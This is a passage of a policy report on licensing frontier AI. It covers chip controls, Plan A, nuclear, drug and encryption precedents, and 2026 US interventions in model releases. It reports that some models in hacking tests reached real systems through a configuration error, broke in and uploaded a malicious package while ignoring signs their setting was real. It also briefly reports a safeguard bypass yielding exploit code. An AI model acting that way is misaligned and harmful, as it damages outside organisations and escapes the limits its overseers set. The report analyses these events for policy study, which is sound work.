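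Ordinary export controls are further along, but chips still get past them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $40,000 each, that would be up to 75,000 chips, which together could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days. American policy has also been unsteady. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed customer checks and independent testing on some chip exports, but in March it withdrew a draft rule on worldwide sales, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

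### Plan A and the surveillance objection

The most detailed proposal for using chips to limit AI development is Plan A in *AI 2040*. AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario, published it in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to slow down together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspection. Data centres that train models would publish the size of their runs and prove which code they were running. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. After 2030 the two governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models.

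Critics called Plan A's regulation of AI chips a global panopticon. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the American government already regulates the makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, without watching everyone else. Phones and laptops would not need a licence. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. Alexander accepts that the plan's ban on open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. A government might also adopt that ban but drop the parts of the plan that spread power, such as the duty to publish research.

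This is a good answer while dangerous training needs a large data centre. It is a weaker answer to Kapoor and Narayanan's concern that the necessary surveillance would grow. If a dangerous model eventually needs only 140 chips, inspectors will have to visit many more buildings. Publishing research would also help evaders, since better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need. The drug comparison shows that registration need not burden the public, but controlled drugs still reach people without prescriptions.

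Plan A aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world has the equivalent of ten million H100s, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be the equivalent of 150,000 H100s. Ten million is a modest figure, given that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million in the third quarter of 2026. If one developer could gather all the untracked chips, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days. Plan A could therefore keep a secret project well behind the largest open ones, but it could not guarantee that nobody trained a model as capable as those of 2026.

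Alexander does not expect governments to adopt the plan before 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be clearer. The verification technology would take another one or two years to develop, according to the summary, and chips already in use would lack it. Because sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, chips with the new controls would provide about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power one year after a mandate took effect, and about 84 per cent after two years. If work on the technology began only in 2028, the share would reach 84 per cent in 2031 or 2032, later than *AI 2040* expects superintelligence without a deal. Until then, enforcement would have to rely on cruder controls, such as inspections and a way to cut the power to a data centre.

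## What licensing and state monopoly did in nuclear energy, medicine and encryption

Writers on AI control often cite three technologies that the United States government has tried to restrict. The government monopolised nuclear energy and later licensed private reactors. It requires companies to prove that a medicine works before they sell it, and in the 1990s it required a licence to export strong encryption. Nuclear controls have lasted 80 years and many countries have copied American drug approval, but the encryption controls collapsed within a decade of the web's arrival.

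### From nuclear monopoly to licensed reactors

Scientists, not governments, began nuclear secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues started withholding results, including a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite, rejected it, and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting AI research, present this history as a precedent in *Governing AI R&D*.

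The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear energy a state monopoly. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Research on bombs or fissile material was "born secret", meaning it was secret from the moment anyone did it, even in a private laboratory, until officials declassified it. Because Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry, in 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under licence and gave them access to some of the secret research, but the government kept its monopoly on weapons.

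The monopoly kept the bomb American for only a few years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the wartime project. Britain, which the 1946 act had cut off from American research, tested its own in 1952. The longer-term record looks much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Mark and Scher note that there are no widely publicised reports of any non-state group obtaining one.

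It is hard to tell how much of this success came from secrecy, because treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making fissile material also limited the spread of weapons. One experiment suggests that secrecy contributed less than control of materials. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets to design a bomb. Within about three years they had a credible design, but they could not have built it without plutonium.

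The safety record gives little evidence that state ownership is safer than licensing. The worst accident at a licensed American reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, melted part of the core but caused no detectable deaths. The only immediately fatal American reactor accident killed three operators at an army reactor in Idaho in 1961. The Chernobyl reactor also belonged to a state monopoly. There are too few accidents for a firm comparison, and the reactors differed in design as well as ownership. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. A state AI project would have the same conflict of interest.

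The cost of building licensed reactors in the United States rose several-fold after inflation between the late 1960s and the 1980s, as safety requirements grew and projects took longer. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. However, their builders started with an unfinished design and the main contractor went bankrupt, so regulation explains only part of the overrun. South Korea also licenses reactors and has built them for much less.

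### Approval before sale for medicines

Medicine offers better evidence, because regulators have judged hundreds of drugs and researchers can compare countries and periods. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 also made them prove that it worked, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision, and gave the agency control over tests on people.

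Congress tightened drug regulation after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The old law had let the FDA keep the drug off the American market but hardly regulated experimental use. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, about 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten babies were born deformed as a result. Requiring a licence to release an AI model would leave a similar gap if developers could first give the model to thousands of selected customers without one.

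The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, first worked out how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He fitted this equation to data from 1948 to 1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures recent prescription sales, P measures recent spending on doctors, and N is the number of new drugs already introduced since 1945. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual figure was about 16. A comparison with Britain provides a check on this result. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

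The loss of 25 new drugs a year harmed patients only if some of those drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. It barely fell over four years. He concluded that spending on ineffective drugs had been small, and that the law cost patients a net $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude. They also exclude any gain in safety, which he treated separately.

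The FDA defended the law before a Senate subcommittee in 1973. It pointed out that the decline began before 1962, which Peltzman's equation already allowed for. It also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that this depended on subjective judgements of importance, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change.

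A stronger objection is that sales do not measure medical value. Doctors choose drugs but do not pay for or take them, and may go on prescribing a poor one for years. Peltzman had tried to answer this by checking which drugs expert committees in two states approved for public assistance patients. In Illinois, the committee approved 31 per cent of the drugs introduced before the law and 27 per cent of those introduced after it. In California the figures were 43 and 29 per cent. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, a larger share of the later ones should have been approved. But a committee might leave out a good drug because it was too new or treated a rare condition.

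Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded the name of one valuable drug that Americans lacked. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, later compared the United States with Britain in detail and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, apparently because one very suspicious official could block them. In 1974 an FDA director retracted the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing.

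By then the FDA had sped up its reviews without any change in the law, but the gap did not close. The Cato Institute's *Rx* reports a study by Wardell's university that covered nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979. It found that three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. But some of those drugs were dangerous. Practolol, a heart drug that Peltzman had mentioned at the hearings, damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

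### Wrong approvals and wrong delays

Practolol illustrates one of the two mistakes that any approval system can make.

| Decision | Product is harmful or useless | Product is safe and useful |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Wrong approval: users suffer, and the victims can often be identified | Correct approval |
| Refuse or delay | Correct refusal | Wrong delay: people go without, and few know what they missed |

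Officials have more reason to fear a wrong approval than a wrong refusal. According to Seidman, an FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on bad approvals but none on a failure to approve a drug. An AI regulator might face the same pressure after a disaster. Until then, companies and politicians worried about China would probably press it to approve.

A faster review can do more good than harm. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For an upper limit on the harm, they attributed every later safety withdrawal to the change and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody, which gave a loss of about 56,000 years.

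But deadlines also led to worse decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes research by political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues on drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline. These were three times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn, and two to seven times as likely to receive the FDA's most serious warning. Philipson and colleagues' upper limit includes the withdrawals, but not the harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. A licensing law for AI could reduce this danger by setting a deadline but letting officials extend it if they publish their reasons.

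How strict a drug regulator should be depends on the harm done by approving an ineffective drug and by rejecting an effective one. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) criticises the usual rule that an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. It calculates the chance that would minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes. The final version of the study (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts this chance at 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying a drug that may fail, but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

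The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an AI licence. Let q be the probability that a model would cause a disaster, H the harm if it did, and B the benefit lost by delaying a safe model. If the delay would prevent the disaster, officials should approve the model immediately only when

qH < (1 − q)B, or q < B / (B + H)

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a six-month delay $10 billion, officials should delay any model with more than about a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Drug regulators can estimate some risks this small from trials with thousands of patients, but no existing AI test can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that precisely.

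Delay can also do great harm. The economist Casey Mulligan, in work summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, estimates that a half-year delay in approving Covid-19 vaccines cost the United States about $1 trillion, even though the process was faster than usual. If an AI model could help stop an epidemic or repair software before an attack, many people could die because licensing delayed it.

### Export licences for encryption

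Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. The main purpose was to help intelligence agencies read foreign messages. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home.

In practice, companies could easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits, while American customers could buy 128-bit versions. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2^88 times as long.

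The export controls on encryption worked fairly well on large software companies, which mostly obeyed them, so for several years many people abroad used browsers with weak encryption. The controls worked badly on individuals. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas. Investigators considered charges for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

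That difference matters for AI because a licence meant to stop rare attackers has to work on the people who try hardest to get round it. Weak encryption in popular products was useful to an agency that wanted to read many people's messages, even if a few careful users avoided it.

By the late 1990s the government's position was hard to defend. Companies in dozens of countries sold encryption, American firms were losing customers to them, and online shopping needed strong security. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had also challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. According to Mark and Scher, a federal court agreed that software could be a form of speech, though the case never produced a binding precedent. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of most commercial encryption, whatever its strength, after a technical review.

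Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can measure what the agencies gained from US export controls on encryption, but some of the harm is known. After the law changed, many programs kept the weak settings once required for export to stay compatible with other software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using those settings, so a policy aimed at foreigners was still making Americans less secure 15 years later.

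The government had also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the key with legal authorisation. In 1994 a researcher found a way round this access mechanism, and few people bought the chip. Chips that enforce AI licences would be harder to avoid, because only a few companies can make leading AI chips, whereas anyone could encrypt a call with ordinary software. But foreign buyers would also have reason to distrust a chip that the American government could switch off.

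### How closely each case resembles AI

The three technologies differ in features that largely determine how well a licence can work.

| Feature | Nuclear energy | Medicine | Encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Rarely, though trials need patients and hospitals | None | Advanced chips for training, but far fewer to run a copy |
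| Defined product with a measurable harm | Yes | Yes | Clear product, but harm hard to measure | Product keeps changing, and its worst harms have not happened |
| Spread by copying | Designs only | Formulas only | Whole product | Whole product, if someone leaks or publishes the parameters |
| Breadth of use | Mainly weapons and power | Usually a few illnesses per drug | Most digital communication | Most mental work |

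These comparisons favour control before publication, because AI is most like nuclear energy before a developer trains a model and most like encryption after someone publishes it. The comparison with nuclear energy is weaker than it looks, though, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen sixfold a year, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate. Mark and Scher accept that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building nuclear weapons, and that secrecy would be correspondingly harder to enforce.

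The compromise of 1954 would also be difficult to repeat for AI. Congress could open nuclear power to private companies while keeping weapons under state control because power station fuel can't be used in a bomb without further processing in large, specialised plants. An AI model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may need no extra equipment to help design a pathogen. Filters can separate the two uses only while the model stays on its developer's servers.

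For these reasons, many scholars have looked to medicine and aviation instead. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why drug approval works. The product is usually a particular molecule, the companies are well known, regulators can see the trials, and researchers have studied harms such as liver damage for decades. Companies also have a reason not to mislead the FDA, because they want their next drug approved. That incentive could be stronger in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

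Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the other conditions hold for frontier AI. Customers may change a model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, and it is unclear whether the changed model would need a new licence. Unlike a failed drug, which can sit safely on a shelf, an unreleased model can be stolen and used. They think the greatest obstacles are that the rules would be hard to enforce and that there are no established warning signs for catastrophe.

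Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect products and remove them from sale, added a safety review in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made each stage more workable. AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with reporting and inspection. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach depends on learning from harms, and the first AI catastrophe might leave little chance to recover.

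Even mature drug regulators miss many problems before approval. *How safe are new drugs?* found that Canada eventually withdrew 4.2 per cent of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, and cites a figure of 2.9 per cent from an American study. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a serious warning. Patients need new supplies of a drug, so a regulator can limit the damage by stopping sales. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model this way after its release, so its first approval would have to be much more reliable.

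Mark and Scher explain that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a type of aircraft, then separately certifies that a manufacturer can reproduce it. They would use this approach to decide whether a company may train an AI model, publish its parameters, or sell access to it. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approval regulation, also adapts aviation certification to AI.

Aircraft have a much narrower purpose than AI models, so inspectors know what counts as failure. Engineers can also test a wing until it breaks, while AI testers cannot list everything a model might do. Certification can still fail if the regulator relies too much on the manufacturer. The FAA let Boeing do much of the certification work on its 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

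Mark and Scher's largest practical concern is speed. They calculate that getting federal approval just to collect a new set of information from developers can take up to 208 days. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI's time horizon would grow nearly fourfold over that period. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of the usual procedures. But public comment and outside review also protect against capture and abuse, so a faster regulator would need other checks.

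### What three cases cannot prove

People choose historical cases knowing how they ended, and often because they support a conclusion, so supporters of licensing can cite nuclear weapons while opponents cite encryption. Radio turned out differently from both. The former communications regulator writing for Brookings recalls that broadcasting licences came with duties to promote diverse voices and fairness, which the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or remove. The agency that issued the licences also limits interference from every device that emits a radio signal, including a talking Tickle Me Elmo toy, and he considers those standards a better model for AI.

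Cases where governments did not require licences get less attention. In the mid-1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The United States adopted safety guidelines for federally funded research instead of a general licensing law, and no epidemic followed. That does not prove guidelines are enough for AI, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

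The cases also provide no reliable comparison for the rarest disasters. Researchers can compare American and British drugs, but nobody can observe a world without nuclear secrecy. Eighty years without a terrorist nuclear bomb is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because a constant annual risk of 3.7 per cent would still have left about a one in 20 chance of no attack in that time. Even if the risk was low, the record does not show whether that was because of government controls or because few groups ever came close to building a bomb.

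## The United States in 2026: AI incidents and government control of releases

Between April and July 2026, the United States government asked one developer to limit access to a model, forced the same developer to take two models offline, and asked another developer to limit a launch. No American law required a licence to release an AI model. These interventions are the closest thing to a real trial of government control over frontier AI, but officials did not publish the standard they applied or the evidence they relied on.

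### From a contract dispute to an executive order

In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use, the government's first clash with a frontier developer that year. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The dispute did not stop Anthropic from releasing models, but it made the government's motives harder to judge when the government later stopped Anthropic from doing so.

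In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to the US government and a few dozen security and technology companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Mythos reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems.

Around the end of the month, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* gives two apparent reasons. Officials feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Only the first reason concerns safety. The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

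Officials then tried to design a regular process. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models the way the FDA vets drugs. In May President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the final version cut the time allowed for government review from the draft's 90 days to 30.

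Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under it, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking ability and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. One clause disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

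Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order does not limit how long they may keep it to themselves. Many news reports instead described this as a 30-day review before public release.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. The US government helped test those safeguards before the launch.

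At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

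The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts conflict over what happened next. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes an anonymous White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

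Anthropic then tested whether the weakness had given attackers anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

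The two sides settled in private. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of misuse and computing power for research. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Although the executive order signed four weeks earlier did not require any model to be approved, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

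### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

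OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the public and from people who defend computer systems. The company had planned an open launch but waited until 8 July, when the administration cleared the model for broad release.

The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that some companies received a preview but open-source developers were largely left out.

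The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld on 30 October. The index lists 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. A start-up therefore cannot look up whether its next model would be covered.

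### Models that entered outside systems during tests

Over the same summer, companies began to disclose a different kind of failure. In several tests of hacking ability, models that developers had asked to attack simulated targets reached real ones.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

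Other developers had similar failures. OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The known harm was small, and no company has reported lasting damage. But the same mistake with a more capable model, or with a hospital's network, could do far more harm.

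The harm in Anthropic's cases occurred only because people left a connection open and the models carried on when they had reason to stop. Proper isolation would have prevented it whatever the models did, so the incidents are stronger evidence of poor containment than of AI escaping human control. But they also show that a developer cannot rely on a model to notice the error and stop.

A licence to release a model would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened while the developers were still using the models themselves. Requiring one could make such incidents more common. If a regulator requires evidence about hacking ability before each release, companies will run more hacking tests, and every test risks another incident unless somebody also sets a standard for isolation. Either a licence to train or an ordinary safety rule could include that standard.

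The incidents provide mixed evidence about self-regulation. The companies disclosed embarrassing failures, and OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model on 28 September because it failed the company's own safety tests. As far as is publicly known, no official had ordered OpenAI to do so. But the public knows only about the incidents that companies noticed and chose to report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally.

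### The September accord

Trump chose self-regulation, signing a two-page accord with the heads of leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Several of the companies' leaders, including Amodei and Altman, had recently called for a slowdown or for time for safety measures to catch up, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

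Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, and stop it entering outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

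These controls apply during training and internal use, when the summer's incidents happened, so in that respect the accord is wider than the executive order. But the accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies hire their own auditors, whereas a government would accredit an independent verifier.

The first deadlines have not yet arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the accord has changed what any company does. The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

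### What the delays achieved

The government's interventions in releases were short. The table shows how long each lasted and who could use the model in the meantime.

| Model | Government action | Legal force | Length | Access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Request not to add customers | None | No published end date | Existing partners and the government |
| Mythos 5 | Export licence requirement | Binding | 14 days for approved organisations, longer for others | No customers at first |
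| Fable 5 | Export licence requirement | Binding | 19 days | No customers |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview | None | 12 days | About 20 approved organisations |

At the pace METR reported in November, AI's time horizon grows by about 13 per cent in 19 days. Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, so a delay of two or three weeks did not give foreign developers time to catch up. The delay also gave defenders little time to repair their software. The order of 12 June took away one of their best tools, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that American allies lost cyber capabilities when Mythos 5 went offline.

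Only part of what officials checked is known. Commerce told Anthropic that it had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them. By Anthropic's account, government testers at CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier was added and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown fixed one narrow weakness in a system that the government's own experts already rated highly. CAISI's findings are not public.

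Whether the shutdown averted any harm depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with the models that stayed online. Suppose, hypothetically, that the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million and that a serious cyberattack would cost $50 billion. To justify the shutdown, the government would have to establish that it cut the chance of such an attack by at least one percentage point. If GPT-5.5 could write the same exploit code, blocking the Amazon technique achieved almost nothing. A one-point reduction is plausible if officials had good reason to think that the technique would soon unlock abilities no other public model had. On 12 June they may not have known which was true.

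The absence of an attack does not help show whether the restriction was proportionate. Even if Fable 5 had created a 10 per cent annual chance of a major attack, the chance of one in any 19-day period would have been about half a per cent. There is also no comparison case, because nobody ran the same model in a similar country without the restriction.

The 2026 interventions show that the American government can take a frontier model offline within hours if the developer keeps it on its own servers. That settles part of the suitability question for closed models, but the letter could not have recalled an open-weight model. The interventions are weaker evidence about whether a government should use this power.

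It is harder to say whether the shutdown was necessary. Anthropic's eventual remedy was a stricter classifier, which sends blocked requests to an older model and leaves Fable 5 available for everything else. A cruder, temporary version might have dealt with the danger on the first evening without cutting anyone off. The White House official's account implies that Anthropic refused milder steps, while Anthropic's account implies that it never received enough detail to take any. Outsiders cannot settle this without the record of the conversations between the two sides.

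### The case for acting quickly

The government's best defence is that the danger was new, plausible and urgent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with filters added. A report that somebody had got past the filters was therefore worth taking seriously. Ordinary federal procedures can take months, which would have been too slow.

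Even some critics accept that the government needs the power to block AI releases. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe ones through a transparent process based on technical facts. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

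Just Security's first article on the order goes further and argues that review of models' hacking ability should be mandatory. Testers can establish whether a vulnerability exists and whether a model exploits it, so they can set a threshold more objectively than they could for biological weapons. A voluntary scheme also cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that later changes its mind.

This is a good argument for mandatory testing, but the dispute over Fable 5 exposes a gap in it. The government and Anthropic agreed that the model had found the vulnerabilities but disagreed about whether that mattered. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. By the company's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A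 regulator would need to agree on a scale like this before the next emergency.

### Approval without a law

Critics on the left and right describe the result as de facto licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, both reach that conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argues that the June order created an involuntary approval system from the start.

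OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the government issued an export order against a competitor, and then waited for permission. Nobody can prove that the order caused this, because OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate with the government. But a company can see the risk in refusing without an explicit threat. HSF Kramer advises businesses that negotiating may bring faster and more favourable results than going to court.

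The government had already helped to test Fable 5, but this cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if doing so can lead to enforcement. That would weaken the voluntary testing the framework relies on.

The lack of a published threshold also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming only one political party a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an administration that controls access to a company's revenue could demand changes to what the company's models may output.

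These possibilities are unproven. Some suspected that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the order against Anthropic, and the administration's allies denied it. OpenAI also had to delay a launch, even though it had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. That is some evidence against the idea that the government was only punishing an enemy. But the secrecy is a defect even if every decision was honest, because neither the public nor a rejected company could tell an honest decision from a corrupt one.

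Personal relationships affected the government's response in a way that a statute would discourage. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, and that Bessent was in conflict with the national cyber director over the response. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review saved time but removed a chance for another agency to point out that weaker models could do the same thing.

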